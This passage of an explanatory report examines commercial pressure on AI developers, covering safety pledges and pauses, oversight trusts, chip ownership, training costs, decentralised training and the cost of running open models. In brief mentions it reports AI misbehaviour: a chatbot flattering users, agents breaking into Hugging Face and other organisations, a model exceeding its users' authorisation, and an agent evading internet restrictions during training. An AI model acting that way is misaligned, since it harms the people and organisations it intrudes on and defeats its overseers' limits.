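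OpenAI described this as a mistake in evaluation and did not say it had been pursuing revenue. It is hard to separate the two explanations here, because how much users like an answer is both a reasonable measure of quality and a good predictor of whether they will keep paying. A university that trained a chatbot on student ratings could make the same mistake, though it would have less reason to care how often students came back.

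In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. Many users had become attached to the older model and complained, and OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. The harmful April version did not return, and people may have good reasons to prefer a familiar model. But some of the customers who protested most strongly depended on GPT-4o emotionally, and the reversal suggests that a company that relies on subscriptions has trouble refusing them.

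### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly over how seriously it took safety. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need at each level of AI capability. Anthropic pledged to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped this pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

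Anthropic's reason was competition. It argues in the new policy that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace of development. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that promising to stop alone made little sense while rivals pressed ahead. The company now publishes safety plans and regular reports on its models' risks, and outsiders can compare these documents with what it does.

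Much more money was at stake by then. Less than two weeks before the change, Anthropic had announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Investors who had just paid that price would not have welcomed a long pause, although there is no public evidence that they asked for the change.

A nonprofit in a race could make the same argument. But it lets a company keep going whenever its competitors are close, which is when, according to the race model, companies cut the most corners. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. Three companies announced new leading models in September 2026 alone, so the old pledge would bind Anthropic far more often than the new condition does.

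A company's promise is weak evidence of what it will do if it can rewrite the promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic's 2023 pledge required no sacrifice at the time, because its models were far below the levels that would have triggered it. Anthropic could answer that it published and explained the change, when it could instead have quietly judged every new model to be just below the threshold.

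### Pauses that cost something

Both companies have also stopped work at a cost to themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's August pauses, which came after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes that company's pauses, which came after its models broke into three organisations. Reuters and the Press Trust of India covered the measures OpenAI took in September.

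| Announced or reported in 2026 | What the company stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI: internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls | OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations on 3 September |
| 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | The pause lasted two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August |
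| 31 August | Anthropic: external hacking evaluations, and its higher-risk training environments | Anthropic put the pause in training at several weeks |
| By 25 September | OpenAI: all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | OpenAI made resuming training conditional on additional safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved the release |

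The pauses in August were short and limited. OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout, and Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after announcing its pause. The Business Times reported in mid-August that OpenAI was earning at a rate of more than $40 billion a year. The main cost of the pauses was delay. If a new model would bring in an extra $12 billion a year, each month of delay costs about $1 billion, and possibly more if customers sign contracts with a competitor in the meantime.

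The decisions in September look more expensive. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, then gave up a major release, GPT-6.1 Astra, while it was trying to raise money. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 29 September that it was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company that cared only about the next quarter's sales would have had good reason to release the model anyway.

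But customers would also object to the model's fault. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the limits of what its users had authorised. A bank does not want an agent that enters systems without permission. OpenAI was also facing a Senate investigation over Hugging Face, and another break-in could have led to lawsuits or new laws. The decision served both safety and long-term profit, so it reveals little about what OpenAI would do if the two conflicted.

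A better test would be a product that does exactly what customers want but endangers other people. Anthropic faced something close to this in April 2026, when it kept Mythos Preview from general sale. The model is very good at breaking into software, which makes it worth a great deal to paying customers, but most of the damage from misuse would fall on others. Withholding it is stronger evidence against the profit claim than any of the pauses, even if doing so earned Anthropic a reputation for responsibility.

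OpenAI paused work only after the break-in at Hugging Face had become public, even though there had been internal warnings in May and June.

Nearly everything known about the pauses comes from the companies or from unnamed sources inside them. A pause in training, unlike a model's commercial release, isn't visible to outsiders. The August pause applied to training for deployment, so other kinds of research on the same models could have continued. The reason for the September pause is also uncertain. The Press Trust of India, following OpenAI's report, traced it to an agent that got round internet restrictions during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press connected it with earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

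No noncommercial developer works at the frontier, so the nearest comparison is with OpenAI's own nonprofit years, which are a poor substitute. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It created its capped-profit company a month later and published the full version that November. Profit may not have been the reason for the release, since OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse of the smaller versions, and it could not sell a model that it gave away. One organisation's single change of mind, for which there are several possible reasons, doesn't show how often charities or governments would have behaved better.

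The cases are also a biased selection, because they became known through a lawsuit, a public embarrassment or a company's own announcement. A laboratory that quietly cancelled a profitable but dangerous project, or quietly shortened its tests, would leave little trace. The cases can show how pressure affects decisions, for example through an investor's deadline or a reward based on users' approval, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

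### Open release as a business decision

Developers that publish their weights also face commercial pressure, which can push them towards openness or away from it. Mark Zuckerberg explained the business case for openness in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), published with Llama 3.1. He wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving Llama away did not undercut its revenue as it would for a closed developer. He also complained that Apple had restricted what Meta could build on its phones, and did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. If other companies adopted Llama, their improvements and tools would make it cheaper for Meta to use.

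In the same essay, he made the usual safety arguments for openness, that it allows outside scrutiny and spreads power more widely. But Meta kept some power through the licence, which required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to get Meta's permission to use it. This condition affected only Meta's largest rivals.

Meta's position began to change in July 2025, when Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced as AI approached superintelligence. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI laboratory, only through its own services. In August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models. A month later, according to ETV Bharat, he said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security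 concerns.

Two explanations fit this sequence. Meta may have sincerely believed in openness but kept its strongest model to itself because models had become more dangerous. It may also have wanted to earn money from its best model after spending heavily on a new laboratory, while using a second model to win over developers. Anyone who relied on Meta for open models in 2024 had no way to hold it to the policy.

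Moonshot gives its models away but uses their licences to try to collect from those who profit most. Its licence for Kimi K2, in July 2025, required only that products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name prominently. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, which can cost them money. This requirement starts at a twelfth of K2's revenue threshold. Small users and researchers are unaffected, so K3 still spreads widely, but Moonshot gets some leverage over the companies that could undercut its own service.

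Z.ai chose looser terms for GLM-4.5, which it also released in July 2025. It used the MIT licence, which is very permissive and sets no special conditions for large users, and relied on selling access and coding subscriptions itself. The timing of a release therefore matters commercially, because nobody else can sell the model while its weights are private. A delay like Z.ai's with GLM-5.3 protects the developer's sales as well as the public. The same is true of a closed company's decision to keep its weights private, so neither kind of developer can prove its good intentions by pointing to its release policy.

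Commercial pressure also affects how much safety work an open developer does. The customers who pay for its hosted service are not the people it would need to stop from misusing the model, so spending extra months making the model resistant to retraining would bring in hardly any revenue.

### Whether anyone has said no

OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exist partly to overrule commercial decisions. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees own no shares in the company, but a special class of stock lets them choose a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. If the board then had to choose between profit and the public interest, most of its members would have been chosen by people who would not gain from the profit.

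The trust's only known interventions have been to appoint directors. It chose Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Neither the trust nor its directors are publicly known to have blocked a release, a contract or an investment. The rules in force before February 2026 required the board to consult the trust about changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, but did not give the trust a veto. So the trustees either agreed with dropping the pledge to pause or did not prevent it.

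According to Anthropic's description of the trust, a sufficiently large majority of shareholders can also change its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as protection in case the experimental arrangement goes wrong. Investors could also use it if they disliked a decision that cost them a lot of money, but no such conflict has yet shown whether they would.

OpenAI's nonprofit is publicly known to have overruled the company's leadership only once, when it dismissed Altman, and the employees and Microsoft reversed that within a week. It is also unclear whether the dismissal was about a commercial decision. The foundation's safety committee has had the power to halt a release since at least October 2025, but no public record shows that it has done so. OpenAI has described the 2026 pauses as decisions by the company. If the committee demanded any of them, OpenAI could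 provide the best available evidence that the safeguard works by saying so.

These bodies may have power even without public vetoes, because executives who expect a refusal may never make the proposal, and a board can settle a disagreement in private. Outsiders cannot distinguish a body that always approves from one that nobody dares to challenge. The attorneys general could do so by asking for the safety committee's minutes, and could publish at least how often the committee had demanded a change and whether the company complied. Anthropic could release the same figures for its trust without revealing anything about its models.

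## Who owns the chips and who can afford to train

A foundation oversees OpenAI and a trust oversees Anthropic, but both companies own hardly any of the chips they use. They rent computing power from larger companies, which answer to their own shareholders. Most of the world's AI chips belong to five *hyperscalers*, the companies with the largest data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

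### How Epoch AI counts the chips

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI infers who owns them by estimating how many each maker has sold and dividing those among the buyers. This is easy for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, because Google and Amazon have mostly kept them for their own data centres. It is harder for Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, because it has many customers and few of them disclose what they buy.

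Nvidia reports roughly how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half in 2024 and 2025. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how much individual companies bought. Epoch compares these estimates with each company's *capital spending*, the money it puts into buildings and equipment. The analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in a year when it was building rapidly for AI. Epoch thought that unlikely and raised the 2025 share to about 13%.

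Large buyers also get more chips for their money. Suppose the hyperscalers buy half of all Nvidia chips and pay 10% less than everyone else. The average price is then 95% of the full price, while the hyperscalers pay 90%, so each dollar buys them about 6% more chips than it would at the average price (95/90 ≈ 1.06). Epoch therefore raises its counts for them by 3 to 6%.

Because chips differ in speed, Epoch converts them all into *H100-equivalents*. It divides a chip's maximum speed at one common kind of calculation by an Nvidia H100's, so a recent Google TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software, so two chips with the same rating can differ in usefulness.

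Epoch's chip estimate for CoreWeave, a cloud company that is probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia chips, can be checked against the company's revenue. CoreWeave publishes the power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch converted into a number of chips. Epoch calculated that renting out those chips should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. The hyperscalers disclose less about their AI chips, so the estimates for them are less certain.

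### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It left out the first quarter of 2026 because the figures were not final. Another Epoch AI summary puts the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. Both show the share rising, and the difference between them gives some idea of how precise such estimates are.

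According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, and its own TPUs account for almost 4 million of that. All Chinese companies combined have just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad. Epoch separately estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025. Even with the higher figure added, Chinese companies would have about half as much computing power as Google.

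The owners use only part of this capacity to develop frontier models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that hyperscalers also rent chips to customers and use them in their own products, for example to choose which posts and ads people see. Google says about half of its machine learning computing goes to its cloud business.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025.

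| Developer | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta, with some rented |
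| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Its own data centres |

The estimate for OpenAI has the best support. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from the 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity that OpenAI disclosed, and a separate calculation from its reported cloud spending gives nearly the same answer, 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which may understate a rival's position. For Google and Meta, outsiders have to guess how much of each company's computing goes to its AI laboratory.

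The best estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The main scenario in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) has about 16 million running worldwide at the end of 2025, which would give the five about 38%. If companies took longer to install their chips, only about 12 million were running, and the five had about half. So a large part of the world's AI computing was used for something other than frontier AI, though much of it belonged to the same few owners.

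Renting makes OpenAI and Anthropic dependent on companies that are also their competitors. Google rents chips to Anthropic while developing Gemini. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. An owner could raise its prices, keep its newest chips for its own laboratory, or refuse to renew a contract. It could also cut off a developer it considered reckless, but it would lose billions of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves by renting from several companies.

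### How fast a laboratory's share can grow

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. A laboratory that keeps growing at that pace multiplies its share of the world total by 4/3 every year. Starting from 10%, it would have 13% after one year, 18% after two and 24% after three. The share doubles every

log 2 / log(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years.

Epoch applies the same growth rates to OpenAI and Anthropic together, starting from a combined 20% of the world's AI compute. Their share would reach about 84% after five years and pass 100% during the sixth, so before then either they would have to grow more slowly or the world would have to build chips faster. Epoch calculates that to keep up fourfold growth after that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It doubts that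 this could happen unless AI sped up the whole economy.

Even a few years of such growth would leave less AI computing for everyone else. Control over its *use* could therefore become more concentrated even if the chips' ownership didn't change.

### What a frontier model costs

The best-known direct estimates of training costs are old. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Ben Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated that the chips and electricity for the final training run of GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost about $40 million. They found that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. There are no published estimates for the closed models of 2026, and Epoch has only limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

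Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, might have cost roughly $470 million on rented H100 chips. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the training took around 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, about 1,000 times as many as the largest runs over the internet. An H100 can do at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, and a large training run might achieve 30% of that. Grok 4 would then have needed about 234 million chip-hours, and Epoch assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. If xAI used more precise 16-bit calculations, which the chip does half as fast, the cost would be about twice as high.

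Epoch also finds that the computing used in the largest training runs has been growing by a factor of four to five a year, while a dollar buys about 30% more computing each year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second suggests that costs have recently been growing by a factor of three to four a year, faster than Cottier and colleagues found for the earlier period.

A company with $470 million still could not build its own Grok 4, because the final training run is a small part of the work. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research computing for experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Epoch cites reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on rented computing in 2025, and about half of that capacity went to research and training. That is about $8 billion, enough for 17 final training runs at the lower estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on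 computing in 2026. A developer that follows the leaders can skip some experiments, as the Chinese companies seem to have done, but it still needs enough computing to test which published ideas work.

### Capital spending and scarce supplies

The hyperscalers' capital spending was $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion for the whole year and over $1 trillion for 2027. Some of this spending is not for AI, such as the money that goes to Amazon's warehouses. Across the whole industry, Epoch expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output.

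Even buyers who can afford the chips have to wait for supplies. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's and Google's. The chips also need special high-speed memory, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. A new competitor to Nvidia would probably have to queue for the same factories and the same memory.

Electricity is another limit. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips need more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses. A developer that wants several gigawatts in one place may have to wait for power stations and grid connections even after paying for the chips.

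These shortages are hardest on small buyers. Epoch estimates that the supply of computing for running models is growing threefold to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold, though it warns that the two are difficult to compare. In May 2026, it reported that the price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% that year. OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts, which protect it from sudden increases. A university that needs chips for two months has to pay the current price and may not find any chips available.

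### Training over the internet

Some groups are trying to train models without large data centres by combining computers in different places. In ordinary training, the chips work on different pieces of text and average their corrections to the weights after every step. A data centre's network can do this quickly. Epoch calculates that over a typical home connection, each exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 (671 billion weights) would take about eight days, and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

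Participants can reduce communication in two main ways. Each can train its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing what has changed, and it can send only the most important changes, in compressed form. Both make training somewhat less effective. Epoch reports that splitting a run among eight groups that rarely communicate reduces performance about as much as cutting the computing power by a third. If the same pattern held for 10,000 groups, they would need six times as much computing power as one data centre to get the same result.

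Prime Intellect, an American startup, used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 14 machines with eight H100s each. The machines worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about eight minutes exchanging results.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run that anyone could join. Up to 20 participants contributed to each update of the model, which has 72 billion weights. They compressed their changes more than 146-fold, so exchanging them took about 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training. Other software tested each participant's contribution on samples of text and left out those that seemed useless or dishonest. The finished model performed roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023. It scored higher on a test of general knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%) and lower on one about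 everyday situations (80.6% against 84.3%).

Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join. Epoch uses a price of $30,000 or more per chip in its calculations, so eight would cost at least $240,000. Participants were therefore more likely to be small companies than people with a spare computer.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) made it possible to take part with much cheaper hardware. It divided the model into seven stages, so each contributor's machine had to hold only one. Over 40 days, 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run, which was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in a data centre. No participant ever had the complete model, and Pluralis Research, the company behind the project, wants to make it impossible to extract. Nobody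 could download a model like that and no single company would hold its weights, so it would be neither open-weight nor closed in the usual sense. For now Pluralis has a central role, because its services admitted new machines and saved copies of the model's progress.

In May 2025 Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights that the company had trained further on more than 800 machines around the world. For its next model, the company went back to a single cluster, training a model published by Z.ai for two months on 512 Nvidia H200s, according to *INTELLECT-3* (2025). At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $1.5 million. A small company can therefore afford to improve a good open model, as long as somebody else has paid to train the original and released it.

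Epoch found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts they will, because attracting enough hardware would be hard. At its peak, Folding@home, the biggest volunteer computing project so far, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days, similar to what training GPT-4 needed. The machines behind Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, enough to build an AI data centre that could train a frontier model, but Bitcoin pays its participants. Neither Covenant-72B nor the Pluralis model was larger than the runs Epoch had counted by December 2025, so they don't continue the rapid growth.

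If internet training did catch up, governments would find frontier AI much harder to regulate. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a 2025 governance paper, points out that large data centres are easy to detect and belong to only a few organisations. It also notes that hyperscalers could use similar methods to train one model across several of their own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites. Methods that let volunteers work together could also help the largest companies get round their shortage of power.

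### Public and nonprofit projects

Public supercomputers have gone further than the internet projects. The Apertus team's 6 million chip-hours would have cost about $12 million at $2 per chip-hour. Ai2 trained the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, released in November 2025, on up to 1,024 H100s. It estimated the cost at about $2.75 million at the same hourly price.

Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token of text, so all these projects can be compared with Grok 4.

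| Model | Weights | Hardware | Calculations | Grok 4's total is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer cards | 2.6 × 10²² | About 19,000 times |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² | About 8,000 times |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants, each with at least 8 B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 1,000 times |
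| Olmo 3 (2025) | 32 billion | Up to 1,024 H100s | About 1.2 × 10²⁴ | About 400 times |
| Apertus (2025) | 70 billion | Up to 4,096 Nvidia chips | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | About 80 times |

Governments have started to offer researchers more computing power. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, with computing from federal agencies and from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. A government task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on the full version over six years, which is about what the hyperscalers are projected to spend every 30 hours in 2026.

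Newer plans are bigger. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would raise €20 billion for "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. In October the US Department of Energy announced a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle to build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Solstice would be equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, about a seventh of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If it did nothing else, it could in theory repeat Grok 4's training run in about 39 days.

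A large government can therefore afford to own a frontier-scale machine. But scientists in many fields share public supercomputers, and an agency would have to turn most of them away for weeks to train one large model. It would also need researchers and months of experiments before the final run. Ai2's chairman described similar obstacles for nonprofits.

### Whether open models escape the few owners

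In *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters*, published in *Nature*, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West (2024) argue that openness alone will not spread power over AI more widely, because building a large model still takes data, labour, software tools and computing that a few companies dominate. They accept that publishing a model can make it easier to examine, reuse and adapt. They add that large companies can profit from what outsiders build on their open models, which is close to the business case Zuckerberg made for Llama.

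The projects above mostly support them. INTELLECT-3 began with weights from Z.ai. Nvidia helps fund Ai2's open models and supplied the chips for both Olmo and Apertus. Even the participants in Covenant-72B, who shared no data centre, exchanged their results through storage run by one company, Cloudflare.

However, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier even though all Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world's AI compute. These developers are still companies with larger budgets than universities, so more people can make strong models, but not everyone can.

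The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability is also falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better methods had halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over four years that is six halvings, a 64-fold reduction. If the trend continued, a developer could match Grok 4 in 2029 with a training run costing about $7 million, even if chips became no cheaper. At that price, a university could afford to train a model that only a few companies can train today. But the study covered models from 2012 to 2023, so the trend may not hold for newer ones, and most of the methods would have to become public before a university could use them.

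The risk of misuse depends on what a model can do, however far behind the frontier it is. If an AI of a certain strength could help someone cause an epidemic, today's concentration of chips would delay many groups from being able to train one, perhaps by only a few years. Cheaper training would do much less to spread power than to spread such dangerous capabilities, since a university that matches the 2025 frontier in 2029 will still be four years behind the leading company.

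## What it costs to run an open frontier model

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and they are free to download. The company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* acknowledges that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but reports that it beat the other models in the company's tests. Running K3 at a useful speed takes at least eight of the largest AI chips on sale. Few people own such a machine, but anyone can rent one for about $24 an hour.

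### Why the whole model has to be in memory

K3 is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which means most of its weights belong to small sub-networks called experts. Nearly every layer has 896 experts, and a router picks 16 of them for each token. According to Moonshot AI's technical summary, *Kimi K3*, each token uses 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion weights, or just under 4%.

K3 uses only about 4% of its weights for each token, but the other 96% have to be in memory because the next token may need them. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026) compares the model to a hospital with 896 departments. Each patient sees only 16, but the hospital can't close the rest because nobody knows which 16 the next patient will need. K3 therefore needs about as much calculation per token as an ordinary model with 104 billion weights, but 27 times as much memory.

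At half a byte each, 2.8 trillion weights would take 1.4 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes because Moonshot stores some weights less compactly. The experts hold about 2.72 trillion weights, based on the dimensions in *Kimi K3*, a page by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. At 4 bits each, plus an 8-bit scaling factor for every block of 32, they take 1.45 terabytes. The other 57 billion or so weights, which the model uses for every token, take two bytes each and add 0.11 terabytes.

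Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a machine with eight of them has 2.3 terabytes. Once K3 is loaded, about 740 gigabytes remain for the software and for working memory, which holds the record of each conversation. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide by the developers of a program for running language models, K3 "can barely fit" in one such machine. It needs at least 16 of Nvidia's earlier B200 chips.

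Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators with fast links between them. Hyperstack, a cloud company, says the larger group is more efficient. A chip has to read weights from its memory for every token, but one read can serve several requests if the chip processes them together. A user who ran K3 on 16 older H200 chips reported on Hugging Face that a single request produced 16.8 tokens a second, while 54 simultaneous requests produced a total of 147. Total output rose almost ninefold, although each user waited longer. Different tokens need different experts, so K3 needs many simultaneous requests before they share most of the reads.

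快刀青衣 estimates that 64 accelerators cost over $2.4 million (about 17 million yuan) and draw almost 45 kilowatts, or about $37,500 and 700 watts each. An ordinary Chinese home has a supply of 8 to 12 kilowatts. The 700 watts is consistent with an H200, and a B300 can draw up to twice as much.

### Buying, renting or paying a host

Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens ($0.30 if its machines have recently processed the same input) and $15 per million output tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives a retail rental price of $3 per chip per hour, or about $210,000 a year for eight chips.

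If a complete machine with eight B300s costs $500,000, lasts four years and uses 15 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, owning it costs about $138,000 a year, not counting staff or a building. Buying becomes cheaper than renting after about two and a half years of continuous use.

The table shows how many output tokens a customer would have to use in a year for paying a host to cost as much as having the machine. The third column counts only the output price, and the last column adds the full input price of four input tokens for each output token. These volumes are calculated from the prices above.

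| Hardware | Cost per year | Break-even, output only | Break-even, with input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B300s, bought | $138,000 | 9.2 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Eight B300s, rented | $210,000 | 14 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 64 B300s, rented | $1.7 million | 112 billion | 62 billion |

The break-even volume for eight rented chips is 14 billion tokens a year, or 444 a second, day and night. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that K3 produces about 120,000 output tokens per task in its AA-Briefcase test, where a task takes the model nearly an hour on average. A company would have to give K3 about 320 such tasks a day to reach that volume.

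The machine also has to be fast enough to produce that many tokens, and measurements of its speed vary greatly. The cloud company Lambda ran K3 on 16 B200s, with four input tokens for each output token, and got 298 output tokens a second. At Moonshot's prices, an hour of that work is worth about $29. The 16 chips cost $48 an hour at $3 each, so a customer with this set-up would lose money even if the machine were never idle.

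SemiAnalysis measured 6,083 tokens a second on each B300, or about 48,700 for eight. At the retail rent, a million tokens then cost $0.14. This can't be compared with the $15 price, because it counts input as well as output. SemiAnalysis used coding agents, which usually resend the whole conversation at every turn, so much of the input is text the machine has already processed. But $0.14 is less than half the $0.30 that Moonshot charges for even the cheapest kind of token. If SemiAnalysis is right, renting is cheaper than paying Moonshot for this kind of work once the machine is busy a little under half the time. However, its page also lists a fastest time to first token of 0.6 milliseconds, which is implausibly short for a model of this size, so its other figures deserve some caution.

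Few small companies need anything like this volume. 快刀青衣 puts their bills for hosted use at a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of yuan a month, while renting eight B300s costs about 120,000 yuan. A company may still run its own copy to keep confidential data in-house, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its break-in.

Large hosts also pay less per token. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* puts the cost of producing a million tokens at $0.08 on Nvidia's GB300 racks, which link 72 chips, compared with $0.10 on separate B300 machines and $0.26 on AMD's MI355X. Hardware prices therefore push most users of an open model towards a hosting service, where someone else controls the machine.

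### What fits on a personal computer

The best gaming cards have 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 49 of them just to hold K3. One card can hold a model with about 50 billion weights at half a byte each, leaving some room for working memory.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on one such card matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. If that lag still held, a gaming computer would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. The wait may well be longer, at least for hacking. GLM-5.3, the open model that has come closest to Mythos Preview in tests of building exploits, shares a base with GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion weights. At half a byte each, those weights need almost 12 times as much memory as the card has. Small models may also do better on benchmark questions than on tasks that take hours, because a long task needs more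 working memory and gives the model more chances to make mistakes.

Owners of smaller machines can compress a large model by storing each weight less precisely. Four bits allow 16 values, two bits allow four, and one bit allows two. The rental marketplace Vast.ai lists one-bit and two-bit versions of K3 on its *Kimi K3* page. The one-bit weights would take up at least 350 gigabytes, and the two-bit weights at least 700. 快刀青衣 mentions that enthusiasts barely managed to run an extremely compressed version of the earlier Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, on a top-end Mac Studio.

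Compression introduces rounding errors. Moonshot trained K3 with 4-bit weights during post-training, so the model could adjust to errors of that size, but not to the larger errors that come with one or two bits. *The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2023) compared models of many sizes at three to eight bits per weight and found that four bits nearly always gave the best accuracy for a given amount of memory. Someone with limited memory was therefore usually better off with a smaller model at four bits than with a larger one compressed further. The largest model tested had 176 billion weights and was not a mixture of experts, so K3 might tolerate compression better.

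A patient user could avoid the loss of quality by keeping the experts on a disk. The weights that K3 uses for every token take up about 114 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a powerful workstation. The computer would then have to read about 26 gigabytes of experts from the disk for each token, which takes almost four seconds at 7 gigabytes a second. At that speed, a task of 120,000 output tokens would take at least five days. These times are calculated, not measured, but they suggest that K3 would be very slow, though not impossible, to use without expensive chips.

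### One harmful task

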